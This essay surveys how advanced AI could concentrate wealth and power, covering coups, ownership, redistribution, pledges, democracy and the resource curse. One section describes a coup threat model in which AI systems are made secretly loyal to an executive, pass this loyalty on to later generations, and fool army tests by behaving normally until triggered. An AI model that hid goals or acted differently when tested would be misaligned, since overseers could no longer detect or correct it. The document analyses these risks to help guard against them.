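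If an AI company used a system only internally, it would keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but it would also keep more of the benefits for itself. Suppose the system finds a way to cut the cost of making a tonne of steel from $500 to $300. If every steelmaker can rent the system, competition will push the price towards $300, and buyers will save almost $200. If only the AI company can use it, the company could start making steel, charge $499 and keep $199 of the saving. Nordhaus found that past innovators kept about 2% of the value they created, but that figure would be a poor guide here, because their customers and rivals could usually use or copy the innovation.

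The company might also gain enough power to threaten a government. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart, but that the gap could grow enormously if AI greatly speeds up AI research. A company that kept its best systems to itself might develop weapons that could challenge the American military. That would be a drastic change, since no company earns even 1% of world output today, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

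Keeping several companies equally advanced would limit the power of each, but Cotra points out that a closer race leaves them less time for safety. She would instead require companies to sell access to any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outside inspectors would check that they complied.

If a model were too dangerous to sell, the rule about selling access would also stop the company from using it. That would remove the advantage of keeping it secret, but it could also stop safety researchers from using it. An exception for research would be hard to limit, because using AI to do AI research is what could turn a small lead into a huge one.

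### How a small group could seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how people who control advanced AI could use it to take control of a country. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and the reluctance of these people to follow illegal orders has been an important check on power. AI could replace them all. A president might demand that military robots obey the president's orders, even illegal ones. An AI company's chief executive might build systems that are secretly loyal to the chief executive. Or a few people might keep exclusive access to an AI far better than any other at hacking, strategy and designing weapons.

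Secret loyalty could spread from one AI system to the next. Suppose a chief executive replaces most of the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation passes the loyalty on to the systems it designs, some of which eventually control military robots. The robots pass the army's tests because they behave normally until the executive tells them to act. They wouldn't have to outnumber the rest of the army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

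Researchers have already trained AI systems to hide their goals, but in 2025 the deception was basic and easy to discover. The scenario needs much more advanced AI, and armies would have to trust it with weapons. The main difficulty is that outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were checking. A rival developer with similar technology would be better able to detect a secret loyalty, which is why Davidson and co-authors think the danger is much greater with only one leading project. Having several companies wouldn't remove the danger, though, since a head of state could demand obedience from all of them.

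Their recommendations conflict with the idea of keeping the strongest AI in as few hands as possible. They want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent groups, and armies to buy AI from more than one supplier. They also say that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that companies should design their security to stop their own senior executives as well as foreign spies.

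Wide share ownership would do little to prevent a coup, since someone who commands a robot army doesn't need to win a shareholder vote.

In a summary on LessWrong, Davidson and colleagues describe AI takeovers and AI-enabled coups as closely analogous. In both, a superhuman AI seizes power, either for itself in a takeover or for the small group that controls it in a coup. Alignment, which here means that AI reliably does what its controllers intend, would prevent the takeover but not the coup.

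In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) estimates that if superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved, there is about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Control here means that they can choose civilisation's long-run direction and nobody can remove them.

Routes involving only an AI company's leader add up to about 8%. Torges rates them as less likely because a company's own government could notice it gaining power and step in. Heads of government account for most of the risk. In one of the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. So nationalising AI companies to keep their founders from ruling the world could make things worse if it gave one politician the same power.

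These numbers are largely judgement. Torges gives each route a range, such as 2–10% for the autocracy that overtakes the democracies, and adds up the midpoints. The ranges come partly from intuition and partly from a simple model whose inputs are also guesses. One important input is a 70% chance that a country gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Halving that chance would presumably make most of the routes about half as likely. He also leaves out cases in which power gradually concentrates without anyone deliberately seizing it.

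We can't directly compare the 23% with the risk of disaster in the race model, because Torges assumes that people have solved alignment, while the race model concerns whether they take enough care to solve it. A concentrated project could make people more likely to solve alignment but make a good outcome less likely once they have.

Suppose that with several developers, AI has an 80% chance of staying under human control and, if it does, a small group has a 23% chance of taking over. The chance of avoiding both loss of control and a takeover is then 0.8 × 0.77, or about 62%. Now suppose that merging the developers raises the chance of keeping control to 90% but also raises the chance of a takeover to 35%. The chance of avoiding both falls to about 59%. In this example, merging is worthwhile only if it keeps the chance of a takeover below about 32%.

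Apart from Torges's 23%, I have made up all the numbers in this calculation.

It also treats a takeover by one person and a takeover by AI as equally bad, whereas Davidson has argued that a takeover by one person might be worse.

### Spreading AI while building defences

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine would rather remove the reason for concentrating AI by building defences against disasters, and then spread the technology widely. In the "Breaking" chapter of *The Intelligence Curse*, they argue that a disaster involving AI would probably lead frightened governments to centralise it. They doubt that anyone who gained such power would give it back, and compare the promise to do so with the Marxist prediction that the revolutionary state would wither away.

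Many of the defences are ordinary. Companies that make DNA to order could screen every request for dangerous sequences, including sequences that don't match a known germ. Cities could monitor wastewater for new diseases, and buildings could use ultraviolet light to kill germs in the air. AI could rewrite old, insecure software. Vitalik Buterin's d/acc programme similarly aims to speed up technologies that favour defence and don't depend on a central authority.

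*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) recommends distributing data centres and the chip supply chain across democracies to spread power among countries. It also recommends making sure that many parties keep access to frontier AI.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, accepts that the risks are real but doesn't think reducing them justifies central control. He wants no party, including the AI itself, to have a monopoly on intelligence. In *All Watched Over*, he points out that there really were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy era, yet most people now think the loss of freedom wasn't worth it. The comparison is a useful warning about how governments use threats, but it doesn't settle whether AI should be centrally controlled, because the US could survive a few undiscovered spies and might not survive an engineered pandemic.

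The weak point of this strategy is that many people would have access to dangerous capabilities, and only one of them has to succeed. Drago and Laine admit that spreading powerful technology could help people cause havoc, and they rely on several imperfect layers of defence. Suppose there are five layers and each independently stops 80% of attacks. A single attack then has about a 0.03% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 0.3% with ten attacks and about 27% with a thousand. Real layers also tend to fail together, for example if the same AI system finds a weakness in all of them.

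Time is also a problem. Drago and Laine cited a trend suggesting that it would be almost seven years before AI could do month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. Progress has been much faster. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace they would reach a month of working hours in less than a year, though at 50% reliability. Such models might rewrite the world's insecure software quickly, but fitting buildings with ultraviolet lights would still take years.

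If the defences aren't ready, the remaining options are unattractive. Drago and Laine quote Bostrom's description of a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears cameras and microphones so the authorities can stop anyone who tries to cause a catastrophe. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay about the dangers of a single AI project, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to keep safety standards high.

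A developer can offer wide access to its strongest model without letting everyone download it. It can run the model on its own computers, refuse dangerous requests and cut off anyone who misuses it. It can also give new capabilities first to people who defend hospitals and power grids. This would spread most of the economic benefit but leave the developer in control, so it protects against misuse by terrorists better than against misuse by the developer's own chief executive.

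### Few owners, few developers or strong rules?

Safety gives little reason to want few owners. The best argument for concentrated ownership is that founders who can outvote other shareholders are free to give up profits and slow development. But they are equally free to speed it up, and some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Even if founders can be trusted, they could slow development by holding most of the votes without also receiving most of the income.

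A better argument supports having few developers, but not having only one. Inspectors can watch three companies more easily than thirty, and three companies can still expose each other's misconduct. If training costs or security did require a single project, it could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with competing companies that adapt and sell them. Forethought suggested this to limit the project's power. Even a single project could be widely owned. The proposed international project would reserve 10% of its equity for all countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves, and Bostrom's worldwide share sale could work with one company.

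Strong rules matter more than the number of developers, provided that somebody can enforce them. Forethought reached a similar view about Western AGI projects, concluding that having one project or several probably matters less than how well either arrangement is designed. Enforcement is hard because inspectors have to measure the safety of models that may hide their reasoning, and they need enough independence to stop a company or a president.

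The United States doesn't yet have such a system. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes the commitments that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 as "morally binding" self-regulation. The commitments left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Outside auditors may find problems that a board would miss, but a government would still have to give someone the power to make a company stop training a dangerous model.

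## If there is plenty for everyone, does it matter who owns it?

Efficiency and safety give little reason to want only a few people to own the economy. But if automation makes the world so rich that a tiny share of its income could keep everyone else comfortable, there may also be little reason to object.

### Living on a thousandth of world income

The world now produces roughly $120 trillion in goods and services a year, or about $15,000 for each of its eight billion people. Suppose output grows a thousandfold and the owners of the machines keep 99.9% of it. The remaining 0.1% would equal everything the world produces today, and splitting it equally would give everyone about $15,000 a year without working. That is more than most people live on now, though matching the average American income would take about six times as much, or 0.6% of output.

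The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calculates in *Open Thread 415* that keeping people as well off as they are today would require redistributing 1% of wealth after hundredfold growth, or 0.0001% after millionfold growth. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so he expects the world to manage it. Zvi Mowshowitz sees no problem if one person owns a comfortable flat and another owns the Andromeda galaxy. He would gladly take a thousandfold rise in wealth and an end to ageing in a world where other people own galaxies, as long as its politics were stable.

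Until the economy has grown that much, however, the necessary share is not small:

| Growth per year | Time until output is 1,000 times today's | Share of income equal to today's output, after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 234 years | 74% |
| 10% | 72 years | 39% |
| 30% | 26 years | 7% |
| 100% | 10 years | 0.1% |

Alexander accepts that a lot of people in the first industries to be automated may have a very bad time before the economy has grown enough. Savings would help, since $25,000 in the stock market might be worth $2.5 million after hundredfold growth. But 42% of Americans owned no stock in 2022.

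### What could go wrong with the thousandth

People without wages or capital would get the 0.1% only if someone gave it to them. Mowshowitz points out that once they have no leverage, any support they receive is charity, even if it comes from a government. Dario Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the hard part would be spreading the benefits to everyone, not encouraging growth, according to Fortune (2026).

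The money also has to buy what people need. Machines can make more food and furniture but not more land. Suppose land rents take 5% of world income today and still take 5% after output has grown a thousandfold. The same plot then costs a thousand times as much to rent. If people without capital spent their entire 0.1% on land, they could rent only 2% of it. To keep using half the world's land, they would need another 2.5% of world income, which raises the share they need about 26-fold, from 0.1% to 2.6%. That is still much less than governments redistribute now.

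In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), Alexander himself expects land on Earth and old art to rise sharply in value, and mentions both as possible investments. Homeowners would gain from higher land values and tenants would lose.

Finally, the payments have to last, because people with no other income can't replace them. If the payments have a 1% chance each year of stopping for good, they have a 37% chance of lasting a century. If medicine let people live for a thousand years, they would almost certainly outlive the payments at that same yearly risk.

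### Laine's fear and Alexander's answer

Rudolf Laine, who wrote *The Intelligence Curse* with Luke Drago, accepts that everyone might be comfortable. In the essay Alexander was replying to, he describes the best case as a much richer, more unequal Norway where nothing ever changes, with AI in place of oil. He is horrified that nobody could rise. Founding a company would no longer make anyone rich, and because everyone would have equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes would grow at the same rate and stay in the same order. People would be important because of family connections, such as an uncle who had once worked at OpenAI. Children would live "in the shadow of their parents, with social mobility extinct".

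This is a milder forecast than Trammell and Patel's, in which the gaps keep widening. Laine needs only that they stop closing.

Laine also doubts that governments would correct the problem. He thinks democracies look after their citizens partly because a strong country needs educated, fairly free workers, who then demand a vote and a share of the wealth. Once machines do the work, countries that neglect their people no longer fall behind.

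Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt the forecast, though some are not reassuring. The first is that AI might kill everyone. He also imagines an AI benevolent enough to even out wealth on its own, but he is not optimistic, because a company would have to tell its AI to follow its own moral judgment rather than obey the company.

The reply Alexander takes most seriously is that governments will intervene. Governments will have many chances to demand that AI obey them over its makers, and if several groups have powerful AI, none may be strong enough to overthrow the state. Voters who tolerate billionaires today, when capitalism still needs them, might be less generous to "immortal unemployed plutocrats". A tax that kept fortunes growing more slowly than the economy would eventually make people equal. Alexander finds this outcome "pretty likely". He and Laine differ mainly on whether voters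 could still enforce such a tax.

His other replies are more speculative. There are about 3,000 billionaires and 400 billion stars in the galaxy, or more than 130 million stars per billionaire, so the rich would need other people to settle them. They might each rule a planet and compete for subjects by offering a better life. But this has the same problem as Curtis Yarvin's company-states, since a ruler whose machines do everything has no economic reason to want another subject. Alexander also considers whether the rich might leave everyone else on Earth.

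Saving might create new ranks among people who start with nothing. Suppose everyone receives $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who saves half has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spends everything has just the next $50,000. This answers Laine's claim that everybody's position would freeze at the start. But people alive today could invest for centuries before most of humanity is born, and someone born into the later, slower economy would have even less chance of catching up.

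In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), Alexander responds to a popular worry in Silicon Valley that people have only a few years to get rich before they fall into a "permanent underclass". He thinks futures in which a few oligarchs take everything are a narrow range of outcomes between extinction and plenty for all. He argues that even in those futures, the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei has promised to give away 10% of his wealth.

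Many readers objected to Alexander's example of the moon. He then clarified that he was addressing anxious, well-off people, and that he does consider oligarchy and coups by AI executives serious concerns. He sees them as concerns about democracy, freedom and the meaning of life, and thinks people should fight them instead of trying to join the oligarchs. He and Laine therefore agree about a good deal. Alexander has shown that a professional with savings probably needn't fear poverty, but Laine mainly feared other things.

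### What AI founders have promised to give

The moon example is a joke, but the arithmetic behind it is sound. If a hundred equally rich people owned everything, and one of them gave away 10% while the rest gave nothing, they would together have given away 0.1% of all wealth. So the argument can hold even if a great many owners give nothing.

The best-known promise is the pledge by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80% of their wealth. In January 2026, Forbes estimated each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion (Fortune, 2026), which made the pledge worth about $21 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that it was worth nearly $80 billion by October and $112 billion at the November IPO price.

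According to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), Anthropic's own filing describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable. The company also matches some employees' donations at up to three to one and plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Fortune noted in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) that the value of all this giving depends on the share price. That is partly an advantage, since the pledge will be worth most if AI makes its owners enormously rich.

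For now the sums are small beside the world's needs. Divided among eight billion people, $112 billion would be a single payment of $14 each. Pollard also cites a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the rise of the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. That is about 0.03% of world income, already a third of the way to a thousandth, but the thousandfold growth has not happened.

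A legally binding arrangement is safer than a pledge, but people can renegotiate it. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its nonprofit. Alexander thought this was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion and the company paid out $10 trillion. Under the cap, investors would have received $1 trillion and the nonprofit $9 trillion. The restructuring of October 2025 replaced the cap with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit's 26% stake would give it $2.6 trillion of the same payout.

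A donor can't take back stock given to a charity, but the charity may be slow to spend it. The OpenAI Foundation's grants in 2025 came to about 0.02% of the value of its stake. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Elon Musk spends about an hour a week on his $16 billion foundation, and that most of its 2025 giving went to another Musk nonprofit. By contrast, Bill Gates announced in 2025 that his foundation would spend about $200 billion over two decades and then close.

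Gates and Warren Buffett also started the Giving Pledge in 2010, whose signers promise to give at least half their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. The pledge is a moral commitment with no legal force, and many signers have grown richer since making it. This can happen even if they are acting in good faith, because a fortune that earns 10% a year still doubles about every ten years if its owner gives away 3% annually.

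Donors also choose their causes. Charities working on everything from global health to animal welfare are seeking donations from Anthropic's newly rich staff, although many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that much of the money will go to groups tied to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where a dollar does the most good. Such donors have good reason to help people in extreme poverty now. If everyone already had $15,000 a year, the donors might reasonably decide that their money would do more good for animals or future generations.

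According to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*, Amodei has complained that many rich people, especially in technology, have a "cynical and nihilistic" attitude that philanthropy is fraudulent or useless. If this is true of the other owners, everyone else might depend on a very small number of people like him.

### Do the very rich run out of things to want?

Owners' giving would be easier to rely on if they eventually had more than they could use. An extra dollar generally matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, which is why Goldstein and Salib think that taxes and transfers can raise total welfare. But a tax would barely hurt owners with that much money, so their wealth would be as much a reason to tax them as to trust them to give.

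Some wants also grow with wealth. Suppose two collectors with $1 billion each would spend it all on the same painting. If their fortunes grow a thousandfold, the price can rise to $1 trillion, and the buyer still has nothing left over. Alexander grants that some people might for ever resent a neighbour for owning a bigger moon, but points out that Malala Yousafzai and Dolly Parton have kinds of status that don't depend on being the richest. Competition for status can even produce gifts, as when wealthy Romans competed to pay for public baths and games. Modern owners might do the same, although people who compete for gratitude will prefer gifts that everyone notices.

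Space settlement is a harder case because it has no natural end. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents an optimistic scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and argues that powerful AI would create "a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone". In the scenario, payments to each citizen rise from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Yet the group also discusses what kind of auction should divide up the galaxies, and no auction would be needed if everyone could have as many as they wanted.

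Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do with the Andromeda galaxy. One possible answer is to live longer. If people could run their minds on computers, a thousand times as much energy might let them live a thousand times as long. Few people would be tired of living by the time their money ran out, so how long they lived would depend on how much they owned.

For an owner with an unlimited project, every dollar given away is a dollar less for the project, however rich the owner is. But a thousandth of income is very little. In the earlier example of an automated economy, machines produce output worth 30% of the capital stock each year and the economy grows by 10%. If an owner gives away 0.1% of that output instead of investing it, the owner's capital grows by 9.97% a year. After a century, the owner is 2.7% poorer than a rival who gave nothing, and after a thousand years, 24% poorer.

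If owners are competing for unclaimed stars, even giving away a little could matter to them, and over time those who give least will own the most. A tax that applies to everyone avoids this problem, because no owner falls behind the others by paying it.

### Depending on someone else's goodwill

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never uses it. He calls this domination. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may do as he likes all day, but only because the master lets him, and he has to keep the master in a good mood. On this view, people who receive payments every month for life are unfree if the owner who pays them could stop at any moment. They would count as free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes with them.

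Larger payments wouldn't solve the problem. Someone who gets $15 million a year from an owner has as much reason to flatter the owner as someone who gets $15,000, and more to lose.

Critics of Pettit, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that a power to interfere reduces freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. This objection is reasonable where custom or self-interest restrains the powerful, but it is weaker here. Little except kindness would restrain an owner who doesn't need the recipients for anything, and the recipients would depend on that kindness for centuries.

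Pettit's argument doesn't require equal wealth. A pensioner with a legally enforceable right to an income doesn't have to please the taxpayers who fund it. So the argument is strongest against private charity and weaker against a guaranteed income, as long as the recipients can still remove a government that tries to abolish that income.

The philosopher John Rawls thought justice required more than a guaranteed income. He gave equal political liberties priority over his better-known principle that inequalities are acceptable if they benefit the worst-off. An economy that grew a thousandfold and gave away 0.1% might therefore fail to satisfy him even if the worst-off benefited. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he rejected what he called welfare-state capitalism, in which a small class may own nearly all productive property while the state tops up the incomes of people who fall short. He thought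 the owners would control the economy and, indirectly, politics, and that the people at the bottom might come to feel like dependants and withdraw from public life.

Rawls preferred a property-owning democracy, which spreads capital and education widely from the start so that fewer people need income support later. (He also thought a democratic form of socialism could be just.) Under full automation, education would no longer earn anyone a living, so only spreading capital could reduce the need for support.

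A small share is enough with capital too. In the same automated economy, owners invest half of what their machines produce, which replaces worn-out machines and pays for the 10% growth. If everyone else together owned 0.2% of the world's capital and also invested half of what it produced, they could spend a thousandth of world output every year without their share ever shrinking. If the owners can easily spare the income, they can just as easily hand over the capital once, so that nobody has to rely on their continued generosity. But the owners would keep the other 99.8%, so this would address Pettit's worry about dependence much better than Rawls's worry about politics.

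## Can democracy last when a few own nearly everything productive?

A guaranteed income frees people from relying on the owners' kindness only as long as voters can remove politicians who try to cut it. If the owners come to control the government, or if the government stops needing the public, the guarantee may not last.

Automation could change the balance of political power. Most discussion of AI and democracy is instead about problems such as deepfakes, bots and algorithms that make people angrier. The online essay *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* points out that these only manipulate information within a political system whose balance of power stays roughly the same.

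### Why the rich shared power

Democracy is fairly new, and *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) argues that it depends on unusual conditions that may not last. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have an influential theory of what those conditions were. They argue that riots and strikes in nineteenth- and twentieth-century Europe threatened both the safety of the rich and the output of their factories, so the rich gave up some of their wealth and power for fear of losing much more.

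Suppose the owners have wealth of 100 and face a 20% chance of losing it all in a revolt. Their expected loss is 20, so they will give up as much as 20 to remove the danger. If automated policing cuts the chance to 1%, they will give up only 1. Owners who dislike risk would pay somewhat more in both cases.

Growth complicates this because much richer owners might buy peace with very generous payments while giving up almost none of their share. If their wealth grows from 100 to 100,000, avoiding even a 1% chance of losing it all is worth 1,000 to them, or ten times everything they had before.

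The theory also has to explain why the rich gave people votes and not just money. Goldstein and Salib describe this as a problem of credibility. The danger of a revolt comes and goes, and everyone knows the rich may break their promises once it has passed. If a revolt is a threat in only one year out of ten, people can expect one payment a decade. If they can vote, they can tax the rich every year, and the rich would need broad consent or a coup to take the vote away. So people may call off a revolt in return for the vote when a promise of money wouldn't be enough.

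If the threat of revolt disappeared permanently, it would no longer give the owners in an undemocratic country a reason to introduce democracy. Existing democracies are in a better position, because the owners would have to take away a right that people already have. Suppose voters tax away 30 of the owners' 100. A successful coup would give the owners the full 100, and a failed one would leave them with nothing, so they would gain on average only if the chance of success were above 70%. If the tax were 50, that threshold would fall to 50%. Heavy taxes would therefore make a coup more tempting, as would obedient military robots, which would raise its chance of success.

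Fear may not have been the only reason for extending the vote. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico have argued that much of Britain's elite gained from a wider electorate, because it pushed politicians to spend on public services instead of favours for a few. The sociologist Charles Tilly emphasised that states needed their citizens' taxes and military service. Full automation would undermine that reason about as badly as the one Acemoglu and Robinson give.

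Tech Policy Press' *When We Are No Longer Needed* argues that elites are already losing their incentives to share power, as AI frees billionaires from having to bargain with workers. This seems premature, since American businesses still pay workers more than half of the income they generate.

### AI income and oil income

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons. People's work produces taxes and profits, and people can affect who stays in power by voting or threatening to revolt. If AI removes the first reason, states and companies no longer gain anything by investing in people, which Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse.

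The term "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than other countries. A government that gets its money from these resources gains little revenue by building schools. Drago and Laine apply this reasoning to the claim that parents will always want human teachers. They agree that parents will, but doubt that anyone will have a reason to fund the schools.

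Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's government revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and mining provides about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse is taking hold when other countries' revenues start to look like these. This test is crude, because Norway and Congo get nearly the same score.

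AI could leave a government even less dependent on its people than oil does. Oil states still need people to run the wells, staff the ministries and protect the rulers. They also know that the oil will run out or lose its value, which gives them a reason to develop other industries and train workers for them. AI won't run out, and it could eventually do the work of civil servants and guards as well.

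Drago and Laine add that competition between countries would discourage generosity, since a country that taxed its AI companies to pay a basic income could fall behind one that didn't. Whether it did would depend on the tax. A tax on what owners consume would reduce investment much less than a tax on their profits, though owners might still move abroad to avoid it.

### What happened in countries with oil

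The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970, came under a long-lasting autocrat in the 1970s, and received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's small circle kept the money.

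Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. Oman's sultan came to power in the middle of an armed rebellion, and a welfare state helped win people over. They find a similar pattern in most of the Gulf monarchies. So resource income doesn't always make rulers neglect their people, but the exceptions arose from threats that automated policing might remove.

Drago and Laine therefore take little comfort from Oman. A ruler who became generous out of fear still has no economic reason to care about the public and could return to repression. They also expect AI to help states spot nearly every serious threat early, and cheap, effective drones could make an armed uprising hopeless.

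Norway is a more encouraging exception. Its public wealth fund is worth $2.2 trillion, or nearly $400,000 per citizen, and the country remains a healthy democracy. But it was already one before it found oil. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points to its stable democratic government since 1905, its working legal system, its critical press and its low corruption. A wider study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

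This suggests that today's democracies have a much better chance of surviving AI wealth than the average oil state would. But Norway is an incomplete test, because most of its government revenue comes from sources other than oil, and the state still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

Drago and Laine also discuss Congo, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The country has an estimated $24 trillion in untapped minerals, yet about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Minerals in the ground aren't income, and decades of war would have kept the country poor anyway.

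Political scientists also disagree about whether oil causes dictatorship at all. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that oil generally didn't make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm began around the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends heavily on who receives the income, and the state may be the most dangerous recipient.

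### How market power becomes political power

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how a few AI companies could gain power over a government that is still formally democratic. Carvalho presents this as part of a worst case, not a forecast.

In Carvalho's scenario, competition with China leads the government to exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data so that they can build faster. The government also helps to finance them, protects them from spies and perhaps limits competition among them. Its backing lets the companies borrow cheaply, so they can buy chipmakers, power plants and the businesses that use AI. Carvalho calls the result an "AI black hole" because it absorbs so much of the economy.

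Customers may also become trapped. Suppose a firm spends $10 million a year on accountants, and an AI company offers to do the work for $2 million. The firm accepts and dismisses its accountants. If rebuilding the department would cost the equivalent of $10 million a year, the AI company can later raise its price to almost that much. A competitor could undercut it, so it can do this only if there are few suppliers and they avoid competing on price.

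The companies could buy influence through lobbying, political donations and the media. Carvalho adds two less familiar routes. As people lose their jobs, income tax revenue falls while more people need support, so the government has to get its money from the AI sector. The companies can then bargain over how the government spends it. They could also threaten to withdraw their services. If AI did most of a country's work, cutting off access would amount to a national strike called by one boss. A company could also quietly give a critic a worse version of its AI, and the critic might never be able to prove it.

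Much of this depends on how hard it is to copy the best AI. Carvalho wrote days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a powerful model that anyone could download. If people can run human-level AI cheaply on their own computers, nobody can threaten to take it away. Some companies might still gain a lot of power by building popular services on cheap models, as Google and Facebook did on the internet. But they would probably have less power than companies would have in the black hole scenario.

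This kind of power comes from having few suppliers. Even if every citizen owned one share in the only AI company, the people who ran it could threaten to cut off a foreign country or a domestic critic. The power that comes from political donations depends more directly on who has the money.

Carvalho also argues that even in a competitive AI market, the rich would no longer need other people's skills or labour, so they would have less reason to support public education, healthcare or a basic income. They might also see less of other people, because owners with enough robots wouldn't need workers around them. Feudal lords weren't democratic, but they lived among the stewards, clerks and blacksmiths who ran their estates, and custom obliged them to protect these workers.

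Taxing such an owner could be difficult too. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and uses the money to pay for food, cleaners and cooks, and the government taxes it at several points. If the factory makes robots instead, and the robots grow the family's food and clean its house, the family might hardly buy or sell anything that the government could tax. The government could still tax the factory itself, if it were strong enough to collect.

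### Losing several kinds of influence at once

The theories so far mostly involve an elite that wants to keep more for itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without anybody trying to take it. Companies would adopt AI to keep up with competitors, governments to keep up with other countries, and individuals because they found it useful or enjoyed its company.

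They distinguish between two ways people keep institutions working in their interest. One is deliberate, such as voting, boycotting a company or going on strike. The other happens automatically because institutions need people. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and people have that money mainly because employers need their work. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy. If most income stopped going to ordinary households, businesses would have much less reason to make what those households want.

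States depend on people for taxes, security and the administration of law. Soldiers can refuse orders, and they come from families and neighbourhoods that a government has to treat with some care. If AI replaced soldiers, these restraints on government would disappear, and surveillance could stop a protest before it became large enough to matter. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI for advice and for drafting and carrying out laws, so a vote might change very little.

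Culture could change in a similar way. A movement that ruins its followers' lives usually weakens itself, because it needs living people to spread it. If AI systems could spread ideas to one another, an ideology could be much worse for people and still survive.

Kulveit and colleagues think these losses would reinforce one another. Suppose strikes, taxes, soldiers' consciences and elections each have a 30% chance of failing as a check on power. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is about 0.8%, but if the same technology undermines all of them, that chance could be close to 30%.

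If people lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve the economic problem but create a political one, because citizens would depend on the state for money while the state would no longer need money from them. They would have to rely on the government continuing to behave well.

David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, told Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He expects activism to be the only influence left to people without an economic role. A government might then regard millions of unemployed, politically active citizens as a burden that less democratic rivals don't have.

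There is little direct evidence for the whole process, because no society has functioned without human labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will advance without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. Mass unemployment might instead lead voters to block further automation while they still could. The later stages could also take long enough for people to notice and respond, though Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies would use their growing wealth to argue against any response.

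### Rich countries already support people who don't work

Pensioners are a counterexample to the claim that governments only look after productive people. Most no longer work, yet rich countries spend heavily on their incomes and healthcare. Poverty among older Americans fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and Carvalho cites research that attributes the whole improvement to higher Social Security benefits. He thinks the system is financially unsustainable but that politicians can't dismantle it. Rich countries also support disabled people whose labour employers value very little, and who have far fewer votes than pensioners.

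States don't simply ignore people who produce no return. Voters support programmes for old and disabled people partly out of compassion and partly because they expect to grow old and might become disabled themselves. Taxes are compulsory, so governments don't have to rely on companies' generosity to pay for these programmes.

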